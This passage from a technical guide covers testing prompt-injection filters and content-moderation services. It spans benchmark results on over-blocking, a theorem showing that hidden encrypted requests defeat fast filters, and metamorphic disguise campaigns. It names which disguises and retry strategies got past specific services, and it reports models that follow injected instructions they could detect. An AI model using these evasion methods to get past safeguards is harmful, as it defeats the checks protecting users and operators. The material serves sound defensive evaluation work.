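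The bound also depends on correct labels. If a language model supplies them, the team has to allow for its mistakes. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) gives a method for doing this by adjusting the pass threshold.

If a feedback-guided fuzzer sends 100 inputs and bases each one on earlier results, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial rather than 100. That trial can still be strong evidence. Suppose the campaign breaks 90% of weak filters but only 10% of strong ones. If it fails to break the team's filter, the odds that the filter is strong rise by a factor of 0.9/0.1 = 9. But if the campaign breaks 85% of strong filters, failing to break the team's filter raises the odds by a factor of only 0.15/0.1 = 1.5. To estimate these rates, the team has to run the campaign on filters it already knows to be weak or strong.

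### An attacker who retries

A 1% miss rate sounds low, but an attacker can try again. The chance that at least one of 300 independent attempts gets through is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

After 300 clean cases, the team still can't rule out a miss rate just below 1%. At that rate, an attacker would have about a 95% chance of getting through at least once in 300 attempts, and an even chance in 69.

Real attempts are not fully independent. Sending the same text 300 times to a pattern-matching filter gives 300 identical verdicts. If the attacker sends 20 variants of each of 15 templates, and outcomes within a template have a correlation of 0.3, the chance of success is about 58% under the beta-binomial model. But an attacker who learns from each verdict can do better than one who guesses at random. If the filter's verdicts vary by chance, repeating the same text may be enough to get it through.

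The guardrail's miss rate would have to be about 0.017% to keep the chance of any success in 300 independent attempts below 5%. To show this, the team would need to run about 17,500 independent attacks without a miss. Limiting the number of attempts takes less testing. If the application suspends an account after ten blocked attacks, a 1% miss rate gives an attacker about a 10% chance of success per account, though the attacker may open more accounts.

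### A theorem about fast filters

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, if time-lock puzzles exist, no amount of testing or repair can produce a fast filter that works for every possible language model. A time-lock puzzle is a cryptographic problem that its maker can create quickly but that others can solve only after a set amount of computation.

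In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request so that the solution to such a puzzle unlocks it. The attacker then hides the encrypted request in ordinary-looking text. A program that writes text uses random numbers to choose among likely words, and the attacker can replace those numbers with encrypted data that looks just as random. The result might read like a customer's question about delivery times. The language model recovers the encrypted request, solves the puzzle to unlock it, and carries it out.

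A filter that runs much faster than the model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it can't distinguish the disguised requests from innocent prompts. It therefore blocks almost the same share of both.

The theorem proves only that such models exist. Ball and colleagues built theirs for the proof and concede that its behaviour may be contrived, but they argue that artificial-looking weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks. The theorem doesn't cover a filter that has as much computing time as the model or can inspect its internal workings. Ball and colleagues prove related results for filters with much more time, but these require the model to cooperate with the attacker, for example by sharing a secret key.

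A team can still measure its filter's recall on a defined set of attacks and find out whether a change made the filter worse. If the teapot filter misses an order because of a double space, a test can find the fault and a programmer can fix it. But even a million passing test cases would not prove that the filter blocks every harmful prompt for any model placed behind it.

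## Experiments on fixed sets of transformed prompts

Researchers can compare prompt filters by labelling a set of prompts once and running every filter on it. If one part of the set adds a single difficulty, such as disguised spelling or an unfamiliar subject, a lower score on that part suggests that the difficulty caused the drop. A regression suite in CI works the same way, except that it compares an old and a new version of one filter.

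### Seven filters on the same prompts

For *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim collected 35,000 prompts, about half of them attacks, and kept 3,918 of these for an ordinary test. They added four stress sets, each built around one difficulty:

| Set | Prompts | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | 3,918 | Attacks and legitimate prompts from the same sources as the training data |
| Security-related | 1,472 | Legitimate prompts only: 872 from public collections and 600 written for the purpose |
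| Disguised attacks | 405 | Attacks with leetspeak, look-alike letters or invisible characters |
| New domains | 2,000 | Medical, legal, financial and programming text, half of it attacks |
| Changed formats | 1,998 | 333 attacks and 333 legitimate prompts, each in three formats |

A fifth set sorts prompts by type of attack. DistilBERT and DeBERTa, the two neural networks that Shire and Kim trained, caught about 96% or more of every type, so none of these types accounts for their weaknesses. The published files come with checksums, short codes calculated from their contents, so that users can detect any later change to the test.

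Shire and Kim also trained a classifier that weighs single words and word pairs. Two of the other filters, one from ProtectAI and deepset's DeBERTa-PI, are ready-made injection detectors. The remaining two, Meta's Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3-1B, screen for a wider range of unsafe prompts. The keyword filter is a lower bound and is not one of the seven.

| Filter | F1, ordinary test | Security-related prompts blocked | Disguised attacks caught | F1, new domains | Reformatted legitimate prompts blocked |
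|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word pairs | 0.966 | 41% | 97% | 0.951 | 79% |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 47% | 99% | 0.889 | 78% |
| DeBERTa | 0.988 | 38% | 99% | 0.960 | 81% |
| ProtectAI | 0.904 | 22% | 91% | 0.910 | 45% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 0.804 | 80% | 97% | 0.795 | 100% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.539 | 15% | 32% | 0.190 | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 0.569 | 18% | 48% | 0.792 | 22% |
| Keywords | 0.067 | 23% | – | – | – |

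The ordinary test favours the first three filters because its prompts come from the same sources as their training data. The groups of filters also use different thresholds, so Shire and Kim compare scores only within each group.

DeBERTa has the highest F1 (0.988) on the ordinary test and blocks only 1.2% of its legitimate prompts. But it blocks 31% of the security-related prompts from public collections, 48% of those written for the purpose, and 81% of the reformatted legitimate prompts.

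The keyword filter is an even clearer case. It blocked 337 of the 1,472 legitimate security-related prompts (23%) but none of the ordinary legitimate prompts, so a team that tested it only on ordinary prompts would conclude that it never over-blocks. It caught 3.5% of the ordinary attacks, which means a legitimate security-related prompt was more than six times as likely to be blocked as an ordinary attack.

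Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard block fewer security-related prompts than the three trained filters. Shire and Kim suggest that training specifically on injections causes over-blocking. However, Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard caught only 37% and 42% of the ordinary attacks, so they may block fewer prompts of every kind. The ProtectAI filter, also an injection detector, caught 86% of the ordinary attacks and blocked only 8% of the security-related prompts from public collections. But it blocked 41% of those written for the test, so its result depends heavily on who wrote the legitimate prompts.

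The ordinary test also mixes real and template-made text. The word-pair classifier had an F1 of 0.996 on the template-made quarter and 0.947 on the real text. It would pass a gate of 0.95 on the mixed set, where it scored 0.966, but fail on the real text alone. DeBERTa's scores were closer, at 0.997 and 0.983.

### Why harmless questions about security look like attacks

Wrong labels can't explain much of the over-blocking. Two annotators independently judged whether 200 of the security-related prompts were legitimate, and they agreed on 199. One of them found only three that were not clearly legitimate.

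Vocabulary partly explains these results. In the word-pair classifier, "disregard", "system", "instructions" and "hidden" push the score towards "attack". Shire and Kim found words associated with overriding instructions in 23% of the security-related prompts from public collections. A harmless request for help protecting a legal research tool from hijacking scored 0.85. Shire and Kim could inspect the weights only in the word-pair classifier, so they hypothesize that the same explanation applies to the neural networks.

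*Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) describes NotInject, an earlier set of 339 legitimate prompts for measuring how often filters react to words such as "ignore" or "cancel". Because its makers planted such words in the prompts, the set can miss over-blocking that has other causes.

Another cause is the form of the prompt. Shire and Kim labeled the public prompts that assign the model a role, set up an imaginary scene or ask it to run something. DeBERTa blocked 59% of these and 25% of the rest. People often begin harmless requests this way, for example by asking a chatbot to act as a travel guide.

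DeBERTa's block rate also varied with the source of the prompts. It blocked 37% of the security-related prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots, but 18% of those from OpenAssistant and 5% of those from Dolly. LMSYS supplied 664 of the 872 public prompts, so the overall rate of 31% mostly reflects that collection. Weighting the three sources equally would give a rate of 20%.

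Users wrote the LMSYS prompts in their own words, whereas a language model had rewritten every legitimate prompt in the main collection. A classifier trained on the rewritten prompts might learn to associate their tidier style with legitimate text, and so give ordinary users' text a higher attack score. This, in addition to the security vocabulary, could explain some of the difference between sources.

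Raising the threshold helps little. In one training run, DeBERTa scored 63% of the security-related prompts at 0.1 or below and 32% at 0.9 or above. Only about 5% fell in between, so moving the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 would change few verdicts. This also helps explain why performance stayed almost the same across five training runs even though the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. With F1 kept at 0.95 or higher, DeBERTa's lowest false-positive rate on the public security-related prompts averaged 23%.

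Shire and Kim also tried to repair the over-blocking. They added 419 harmless security-related prompts to the training data and trained both neural networks again:

| Legitimate prompts blocked | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, written for the purpose | 48.1% | 0.1% |
| DeBERTa, from public collections | 31.4% | 31.0% |
| DistilBERT, written for the purpose | 48.4% | 1.2% |
| DistilBERT, from public collections | 46.1% | 39.0% |

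Over-blocking almost disappeared on the specially written test prompts, which resembled the added prompts. On the public prompts, DeBERTa did not improve measurably, and DistilBERT's improvement was too uneven across the five training runs to rule out chance. Adding 100, 200 or 300 prompts instead of 419 made no clear difference.

A team could easily make this mistake in CI. It writes harmless security questions for its test suite, sees the filter block them, and trains the filter on similar questions. The tests then pass, but the filter may still block almost as many of its customers' questions as before. Shire and Kim did not test whether training on prompts more like the public ones would work better.

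### Disguises and formats

DeBERTa and DistilBERT each caught about 99% of the 405 disguised attacks. The training data contained the same kinds of disguise, so these figures are weak evidence of how well either model would detect a new kind.

*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a guardrail, tested on Russian text, that missed many harmful requests when their disguise differed slightly from the version used in training. The disguise imitates typing with the keyboard set to the wrong alphabet, and the test version replaced a few letters differently. The guardrail missed 67.5% of the harmful requests in the test version. After the developers made the two versions match and rebalanced the disguised examples in training, it missed 12.5%. Because they made both changes, matching the letters may not account for the whole improvement.

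Disguises also increase over-blocking. The released filter blocked 69 of 4,234 harmless requests in plain form (1.6%) but 500 of 3,599 in disguised form (13.9%). During development, lowering one kind of error on disguised text, whether missed harmful requests or blocked harmless ones, repeatedly raised the other.

The changed formats in *PIDS-Bench* had a much larger effect on over-blocking. DeBERTa blocked 72% of the legitimate prompts in a JSON wrapper, 80% of those surrounded by extra text, and 92% of those with a prefix that imitates a developer's instructions. The 92% figure is the least certain because the prefix can change what a prompt means.

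Shire and Kim took these prompts from the security-related set, so they were difficult even before reformatting. DeBERTa blocked 38% of that set in plain form, and the average after reformatting was 81%, roughly double. To measure the block rate for ordinary customer messages in JSON, a team would have to put its own messages through the same wrapper, because the 81% figure may not apply to them.

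### Testing on a source the filter has never seen

The ordinary test in *PIDS-Bench* never splits a seed family between training and test data, so it contains no variants of training prompts. But unrelated prompts from the same collection can share a layout, length or recurring phrase. A filter may use these features to identify the collection and predict the label from it.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measures how much this inflates test scores. The study combines 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts. Its main filter runs each prompt through Llama 3.1 8B, a small open language model. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, then converts the numbers Llama computes internally into an attack score.

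Researchers usually train a filter on part of each dataset and test it on the rest. Fomin instead tested the filter on each whole dataset in turn, after training it on all the others. This took 17 rounds, because Fomin had merged one small password-extraction dataset into a much larger one with the same setting.

The comparison uses AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate prompt. AUC was 0.996 in the usual test and 0.912 on the removed datasets, so the share of pairs in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. With three other language models in place of Llama, AUC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points.

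Six datasets came with an official test portion, which allows a comparison of accuracy:

| Dataset | Trained on other prompts from the dataset | Dataset absent from training |
|---|---|---|
| Mosscap, password extraction | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav, mixed | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire, mixed | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron, legitimate emails | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard, mixed | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset, mixed | 80.2% | 77.7% |

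The two columns use different samples from each dataset, so small differences may not mean much. The Enron difference is large, however. The filter wrongly blocked 0.8% of these legitimate emails when it had trained on similar emails and 17.4% when it had not. A company that bought such a filter for its own email could see a similar increase in wrongly blocked messages.

Six of the datasets contain only attacks and five contain only legitimate prompts, so a filter can classify their prompts correctly just by recognising the dataset. A classifier using the same internal values as the filter identified the correct dataset 89% of the time.

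Fomin does not claim that this shortcut causes the whole decline. Removing 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets changed the average AUC by only 0.1 points, perhaps because other features carried the same information. A removed dataset may also contain an unfamiliar type of attack, which would be harder even for a filter that used no shortcuts. None of seven standard methods for reducing dependence on the source solved the problem; they changed accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points.

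The results could also change completely with the underlying language model. On InjecAgent, a set of attacks hidden in the output of other programs, the filter caught 98.9% of the attacks with Llama 3.1 8B and none with the smallest Qwen model. A team that changes the model should retest each type of attack separately, because the filter could have a high average detection rate and still miss every attack of one type.

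The best threshold also depended on the dataset, ranging from 0.01 to 0.73. A threshold chosen on one dataset may therefore work poorly on another, even if nobody retrains the filter.

### Two ready-made detectors with opposite errors

Fomin also ran ready-made detectors from ProtectAI and deepset, both based on the same kind of neural network:

| | ProtectAI | deepset |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests caught | 0% | 99.8% |
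| Jailbreaks caught | 73.6% | 96.6% |
| Indirect injections caught | 8.0% | over 99.9% |
| Password-extraction attacks caught | 100% | 100% |
| Legitimate prompts blocked | 4.2% | 82.4% |

The deepset detector's recall is of little use because it also blocks most legitimate prompts. The ProtectAI detector rarely blocks legitimate prompts but misses nearly all the indirect injections. Its score of 0% on plain harmful requests is less troubling. These requests do not try to replace anyone's instructions, so there is no particular reason for an injection detector to block them.

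Fomin converted conversations into plain text with speaker labels, which may have affected these results, since *PIDS-Bench* shows that added formatting can strongly affect a filter. Even so, the two studies nearly agree on ProtectAI's detector. The F1 and recall in *PIDS-Bench* imply that it blocked about 4.6% of the ordinary legitimate prompts there, and that deepset's detector blocked about 45%. The figure for deepset is far below the 82.4% that Fomin measured but still too high for a customer service.

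### One judge, four sets of instructions

A filter that asks a language model for a verdict also depends on how the developer words the question. Fomin gave Llama 3.1 8B four different sets of instructions and tested each on the same 10,054 prompts, which came from three datasets of indirect injections and three of legitimate text:

| Instructions | Injections caught | Legitimate prompts blocked |
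|---|---|---|
| Ask for a verdict, with no examples | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Mention indirect injection by name | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Include three examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Give the model the role of a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |

Naming the attack doubled the share of injections caught and also reduced over-blocking, so better wording can improve both. The analyst role caught the most injections, but it also blocked 91.1% of the legitimate emails in one dataset, which is not apparent from its average false-positive rate. Blocking that many would make it useless in an application that summarises email.

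Fomin tried a fifth version that asked the model to reason before answering. On every adversarial input, the model ran out of space before reaching a verdict. An application that accepts inputs when it receives no verdict would have let them all through.

Llama 3.1 8B is small by current standards, and a stronger judge may be less sensitive to wording.

### A perfect score that did not survive new attacks

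In *PromptSleuth*, Wang, Zhang and Gu (2025) ran a smaller experiment on Prompt Guard 2. Without further training, the filter missed 177 attacks (59%) in an existing dataset. After they trained it on examples from this dataset, it classified every prompt in the dataset correctly. They then altered the content of the attacks but kept the structure of the task, and when they tested the trained filter on 100 of the altered attacks, it missed 85.

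For the teapot filter, this is like training it on orders to paint the teapot purple and testing it on orders that follow the same plan but ask for the kettle to be polished. A filter that had learned to recognise out-of-place orders would catch both kinds, but one that had memorised the teapot phrases would catch only the first.

If the 100 attacks were independent, the miss rate on similar attacks would be between about 77% and 91%, but they share a structure, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. The perfect score is also weak evidence, because the filter was trained on the same dataset, possibly including the same prompts.

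Wang and colleagues do not report how the original Prompt Guard 2 performed on the altered attacks, so it is unclear whether the training helped. The original might have missed fewer than 85, in which case the training made the filter worse, or it might have missed nearly all of them. A team can make this comparison by running both the old and new versions on every new set of attacks.

The same paper reports similar declines for other defences. DataSentinel, a detector trained with a simulated attacker, missed no attacks on its own benchmark but 49% of those in AgentDojo, a benchmark from another group. On the new benchmark that Wang and colleagues built, the paper gives DataSentinel an overall miss rate of 67%, but rates of 0%, 55% and 28% for its three difficulty levels. These figures can't all describe the same runs, because an overall rate can't be higher than the highest of its parts.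 Wang and colleagues were also promoting a competing defence, which is a reason to give the AgentDojo result more weight.

*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) measured how often paraphrasing a text changes the verdict of six models that classify text as safe or unsafe. The verdict changed less than 1% of the time when a model was confident that the original was safe, but between 36% and 75% of the time when it was confident that the original was unsafe. Several of the rates are round numbers such as 50%, 60% and 75%, which suggests that few texts were confidently rated unsafe to begin with. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the difference between the two groups is very large.

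### From a fixed set to live traffic

Researchers choose the mix of prompts in a fixed set, and it may differ from the mix that customers and attackers send in live use. Suppose that 1% of an application's legitimate prompts resemble the public security-related prompts in *PIDS-Bench* and the rest resemble the ordinary ones. DeBERTa would then block 0.99 × 1.2% + 0.01 × 31% ≈ 1.5% of legitimate prompts. For a computer-security help desk where the share is 20%, the same calculation gives 7%. A team therefore needs to know this share to estimate results for its own application from the benchmark.

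The share of prompts that are attacks matters as much. Shire and Kim calculate that if one prompt in a thousand were an attack, only 7% of the prompts that DeBERTa blocked would be attacks.

*PIDS-Bench* also leaves out attacks that are spread over several messages or written in languages other than English. Its attacker never sees the filter's verdict or tries again, which makes the test repeatable but easier for the filter than a real attack. Fomin's method has the same limit because the removed dataset, though new to the filter, was not written to defeat it.

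Collecting attacks from the web makes a test closer to real use. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) contains 38,675 pairs of web pages, each with an attack page and a control page, built mainly from injections found on working websites. Strong detectors still blocked many of the harmless pages. Their results also varied between four views of the same page, so a team should test the form of the page that its application sends to the filter.

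*BrowseSafe++* also gave the models a user's task to carry out on each page. Some models followed an injection during the task even though they identified it when asked to detect it. An application that relies on one model for both jobs can therefore pass a detection test and still follow injected instructions.

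## Metamorphic test campaigns on moderation services

A company that uses a moderation service from Google or Baidu can't inspect the model, so it can test the service only by sending text and reading the results, as an attacker would. Researchers have tested several moderation services this way. These services detect abuse, spam and pornography rather than prompt injections, but they sort text into two classes, as prompt filters do.

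The tester first sends the service a collection of harmful texts and keeps only those that it blocks. A program then transforms these texts in ways that should leave them recognisably harmful to a human reader, and sends them again. The metamorphic relation is that the verdict should stay the same, so each text that now gets through counts as an error. The result is the error finding rate:

error finding rate = transformed texts let through / transformed texts sent × 100%

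This rate can improve when a filter gets worse. Suppose a team sends 1,000 orders to paint the teapot purple to two versions of its filter:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Plain orders blocked | 800 | 650 |
| Of these, let through after transformation | 200 | 50 |
| Error finding rate | 25% | 7.7% |

The new version misses 150 more plain orders, all of which the old version blocked in plain form but missed in disguise. These orders drop out of the second stage, so the rate falls even though the new version blocks fewer plain orders and no more disguised ones. A team comparing versions this way should therefore use the same list of texts for both and also report recall on the plain texts.

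### Three commercial services in 2023

In *MTTM*, Wang and colleagues ran such a campaign on Google's Perspective, Baidu AI Cloud and Huawei Cloud. They based their eleven relations on the 121 disguised messages mentioned earlier. For each dataset, their program picked 20 words that are common in harmful messages but rare in ordinary text, and altered those words wherever they occurred. For one relation, it added a harmless sentence instead of altering the words.

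The table gives the error finding rates for abusive messages. The second column shows how often each disguise occurred among the 121 real messages.

| Transformation | Share of real disguises | Google | Baidu | Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words that sound alike | 36.4% | 73.4% | 26.8% | 77.4% |
| Abbreviations | 15.7% | 83.9% | 22.7% | 63.4% |
| Words from another language | 14.9% | 57.7% | 38.0% | 76.3% |
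| Extra letters | 13.2% (with symbols) | 72.7% | 12.1% | 56.2% |
| Extra symbols | – | 57.1% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| Look-alike characters | 12.3% | 19.4% | 28.0% | 75.9% |
| Masked letters | 7.4% | 50.8% | 19.8% | 50.3% |
| Spaces inside words | 6.6% | 68.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| One character drawn as two | 5.0% | 30.9% | 16.3% | 52.7% |
| Swapped letters | 4.1% | 64.3% | 10.2% | 54.8% |
| Harmless text alongside | 2.5% | 41.7% | 24.7% | 0.0% |

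The eleventh relation, which merges two characters into one, found no errors in any service.

The paper's summary gives rates of up to 83.9% for Google, 51% for Baidu and 82.5% for Huawei, each for the most damaging transformation. The last two come from spam messages, and the full results give Baidu a slightly higher rate, 52.2%. For abusive messages, the average rates are about 61% for Google, 22% for Baidu and 60% for Huawei when weighted by how often real users chose each transformation. These averages are rough, because the 121 messages mix two languages and several kinds of harm.

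The figures can't be used to rank the services either, because the datasets indicate that Google's service received English text and the other two received Chinese text, in which a space or a swapped character has a different effect.

The zeros in Baidu's and Huawei's columns are probably due to cleaning the text before classification. Wang and colleagues point to a Baidu patent for removing unusual characters at this stage. Google's service let through 68.2% of the messages with spaces inside words, a fault that a few lines of code might have fixed.

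The error finding rates exclude messages that a service misses in plain form. Huawei's service blocked only 288 of 1,000 plain spam messages. Replacing words with abbreviations got 82.5% of those 288 through, which left about 50 blocked. The 82.5% rate excludes the other 712 messages.

The method is fast enough for CI because it needs only one new call for each transformed text. Wang and colleagues compared it with two attack programs that query a model repeatedly to find wording it misclassifies. Against a BERT classifier for abusive English, these programs succeeded 65.0% and 47.8% of the time, while most of the eleven relations succeeded more than 85% of the time. The attack programs also took about 605 and 73 times as long.

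### Whether the messages were still harmful

All these rates are valid only if the transformed messages were still harmful. To check this, Wang and colleagues had two annotators rate 100 messages from each of the eleven relations on a scale from 1 to 5. The messages averaged 4.51 for harmfulness and 4.12 for realism.

An average across all relations can hide one bad relation. If all 100 messages from one relation had scored 1 and the other 1,000 had scored 5, the average for harmfulness would still have been 4.64. The annotators' disagreements were open to review, so someone would probably have noticed a relation that failed completely, but might have missed a partial failure.

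The doubt matters most for abbreviations, which produced the highest rates for Google and Huawei. The program replaced English words with their first letters, and readers may not recognise the results as they would common abbreviations. If the teapot filter lets through an order to paint "the t. purple", it is hard to say whether that is a mistake.

### Retraining on the failures

Wang and colleagues also tried to repair a classifier. They couldn't retrain the commercial services, so they trained their own BERT model on abusive English tweets. They then collected 300 transformed messages that fooled it, labelled them as harmful, added them to the training data and retrained the model.

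| Transformation | Error finding rate before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike characters | 71.3% | 0.0% |
| Words from another language | 76.2% | 5.9% |
| Abbreviations | 76.2% | 2.2% |
| Words that sound alike | 62.5% | 3.1% |
| Harmless text alongside | 12.0% | 0.0% |
| Two transformations together | 81.4% | 3.5% |

The rates for the other transformations also fell, to between 1.4% and 3.0%. Accuracy on ordinary test messages barely changed, from 91.5% to 91.2%.

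This gain in robustness may be smaller than it looks, because the second test used the same relations as the first, and the procedure for choosing words would pick the same 20 again. Several transformations also allow little variety. For look-alike characters, the program always chooses the most similar letter from the Greek and German alphabets, so each of the 20 words has essentially one disguised spelling. A model could learn many of those spellings from 300 examples without learning anything about disguises in general. Wang and colleagues also don't say whether the 300 examples came from messages they used again in the second test.

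Familiarity is therefore enough to explain the result, and the experiments on fixed test sets make this explanation likely. In those experiments, the Russian-language guardrail missed most harmful requests when a few letters of a familiar disguise changed. To tell the two explanations apart, a team could retrain its filter on failures from ten of the relations, then test it on the eleventh with 20 different words.

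The 300 added examples were also all harmful, and Wang and colleagues report no test on disguised harmless messages, so they would probably have missed any increase in over-blocking.

### Recordings and pictures

In a later study with the same first author, *Metamorphic Testing for Audio Content Moderation Software*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) derived 14 metamorphic relations from 2,000 audio clips. They turned harmful text into speech, altered the recordings and sent them to services from Gladia, AssemblyAI, Baidu, Nextdata and Tencent.

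The abstract gives error finding rates of "up to" 38.6%, 18.3%, 35.1%, 16.7% and 51.1% for the five services, in that order. The results section gives the same numbers as averages, which fits the detailed results better, since individual relations reached 100%. Ring modulation, which gives a voice a metallic sound, got between 44% and 100% of the clips through, depending on the service and the kind of content. Moving the sound from one stereo channel towards the other had no effect on three of the services. Some of the groups were small. Tencent's service blocked only 33 of the 100 original spam clips, so its spam rates are based on those 33.

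Most of the services appear to convert speech to text and then moderate the transcript. Many of the errors may therefore come from transcription, and an outside test can't separate these from moderation errors. How far the results apply to a voice assistant depends on what its filter and model receive. If both receive the same transcript, a garbled transcript hides the request from both. The danger is greater when the model receives the recording itself and the filter receives only a transcript.

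Wang and colleagues then retrained an open model for detecting harmful speech and tested it on harmless clips as well as harmful ones. Converting their percentages back into clips gives these totals:

| Clips judged wrongly | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful clips | 354 of 600 | 40 of 600 |
| Harmless clips | 4 of 300 | 12 of 300 |

Over-blocking tripled, although 12 clips are too few for a precise estimate. The remaining error finding rate varied widely between transformations, although the abstract describes it as "nearly 0%", and 8 of 20 insulting clips with boosted bass still got through. These figures, too, come from transformations used in the model's training.

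Pictures of text gave similar results. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *An Image is Worth a Thousand Toxic Words*, tested five image moderation services with 21 relations, and each service let through every test image from at least one relation. The same services caught 97.8% of 150 ordinary harmful images from the internet, but those weren't plain pictures of the same sentences, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the disguises. Some of the disguises also make it debatable whether the meaning is unchanged, since people have to flip a mirrored picture before they can read it. After Wang and colleagues retrained a text reader and a classifier on 1,000 failures, the error finding rates fell from 44–100% to 4–36%.

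### How many violations are real errors

None of these three studies had people check every violation. The best evidence on false alarms comes from *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025). Terragni's group implemented 36 of the 191 relations in its catalogue, described earlier, and ran 561,267 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2. The tasks were answering questions, judging whether one sentence follows from another, rating sentiment and identifying how two things in a text are related. On average, 18% of the tests violated their relation, but the rate for individual relations ranged from 0% to 80%.

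Cho and colleagues then read a sample of the violations and judged 62% of them real errors. The paper gives the sample size as 937 in one place and 967 in another. They drew up to three violations from every combination of model, task and relation, so a relation that rarely failed counted as much as one that failed often. The 62% is therefore an average over combinations, and the share of real errors among all violations could be higher or lower.

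The most common cause of false alarms was a transformation that changed the text too much or too little. For example, one program meant to misspell "capital" produced "apitpul". Other false alarms came from comparing free-form answers, such as when the software didn't recognise that two differently worded answers both meant "unknown". Only the faulty transformations would affect tests of a prompt filter.

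The share of false alarms also depends on the relation. *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025), a paper on the testing tool, reports shares from 0% to 70% across relations and tasks. A team should therefore read a few dozen violations of each relation before letting that relation block a change. This is manageable if the team starts with five to ten relations, as Terragni advises.

Rerunning the failures doesn't remove the false alarms. Cho and colleagues reran 99,099 failed tests nine more times. Among the violations they had checked by hand, 21% of the real errors failed all ten times, compared with 46% of the false alarms caused by a bad transformation. A text that has lost its original meaning keeps correctly getting a different answer, whereas a real error may depend on randomness in the model's output. A gate that counted only the tests that fail every time would discard most of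 the real errors and keep nearly half of these false alarms.

False alarms matter less when a team compares two versions of a filter on the same transformed texts, since many of them will appear in both results. They don't cancel completely, because if a transformation accidentally makes an attack harmless, a more accurate filter will allow it, which adds a violation. So the team still has to read the texts on which the two versions differ.

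### What labelled tests missed

The datasets that Cho and colleagues used came with correct answers, so they could compare the two kinds of test. The approximate shares of all the tests were:

| | Original answer correct | Original answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation held | 53% | 27% |
| Relation broken | 11% | 10% |

In 11% of the tests, the model answered the original question correctly but broke the relation, so a labelled test of the original question would have passed. Some of these violations were false alarms, but the rest were real errors.

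The opposite case, in which the original answer was wrong but the relation still held, was more common. It occurred in 27% of the tests, usually because the model made a similar mistake on both inputs. The relation failed for only 10 in 37 of the wrong original answers, so a team that relied on metamorphic tests alone would have missed most of them.

For a prompt filter, the advantage in the 11% is smaller than it looks, because a template suite that expects the same verdict for each transformed attack as for the original would also catch an attack that gets through only after transformation. The metamorphic test is more useful on unlabelled customer messages, where it can find a harmless message that the filter blocks only when it is formatted as JSON.

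### From moderation services to prompt filters

None of the studies in this section tested a filter that guards a language model. *MTTM* describes moderation services as they were by 2023, and they may have changed since. The catalogue by Cho and colleagues lists eleven relations for content moderation, which match those in *MTTM*, but their experiments didn't include that task.

Filters built on language models may handle crude disguises better than the older services did. Adding random spaces broke the metamorphic relation in 12% of the tests by Cho and colleagues, while in *MTTM*, spaces inside words got 68.2% of abusive messages past Google's service. However, the two studies used different tasks, and *MTTM* put the spaces inside the words that made the messages abusive.

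More recent work has tested how models themselves respond. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each refused more than 95% of the unaltered harmful requests. The 19 confirmed failures described earlier were about 0.5% of the 3,672 tests with altered requests.

The same paper cites a study by Xing and colleagues that is closer to the campaigns on moderation services, though it too concerns the behaviour of models rather than separate filters. The study introduces LLMSafetyChoice, a multilingual benchmark, and defines seven metamorphic relations for checking whether a model's safety behaviour stays consistent when the input changes.

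The disguised attacks in *PIDS-Bench* test prompt filters in some of the same ways. Shire and Kim scored the verdicts against labels, so a low score can include attacks that the filter would have missed without the disguise. Their disguises also don't include sound-alike words or abbreviations, which together made up about half of the disguises in the real messages that *MTTM* is based on. People who write prompt injections may prefer different disguises from people who post spam, but a team can test how its own filter handles sound-alike words and abbreviations with little effort.

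Applying all eleven relations to 300 attacks that the filter already blocks would take 3,300 calls, or about 89 cents at the made-up prices used for the nightly tests. If a fifth of the verdicts changed, someone would have to read 660 texts, which would take 22 hours at two minutes each. Reading 30 random texts from each relation would cut this to at most 11 hours and still show which relations produce mostly false alarms.

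## Scans of whole applications with fixed probes and adaptive fuzzers

A scan of a whole application sends attacks along the same path as a customer's message and checks the replies. It can find faults that a test of the prompt filter alone would miss, such as a chat window that never calls the filter. But it can miss faults in the filter itself, because the model behind the filter refuses many attacks on its own.

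Suppose the teapot filter lets through 200 of 1,000 attacks and the model obeys one in ten of those, so the scan records 20 failures. If a bad change doubles the filter's misses to 400, the scan records about 40 failures, and the share of attacks the application appears to stop falls only from 98% to 96%. If a new model refuses more attacks, the result could even improve while the filter gets worse.

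### How garak works

Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024), in *garak*, describe a free scanner modelled on Nmap, a program that sends data to the computers on a network and analyses the responses. It has four main parts:

| Part | What it does | In a scan of a teapot shop |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | Connects garak to a model or application | Calls the shop's chat service |
| Probe | Supplies attacks of one kind | Hides orders to paint the teapot purple in role-play |
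| Buff | Alters the attacks before garak sends them | Paraphrases the orders or encodes them in Base64 |
| Detector | Checks the replies for one kind of failure | Looks for an announcement that the teapot is now purple |

garak's documentation describes a default mode in which a component called the harness goes through the probes one at a time and runs each probe's detectors. garak logs every prompt and reply and keeps a separate "hitlog" of attacks that appeared to succeed.

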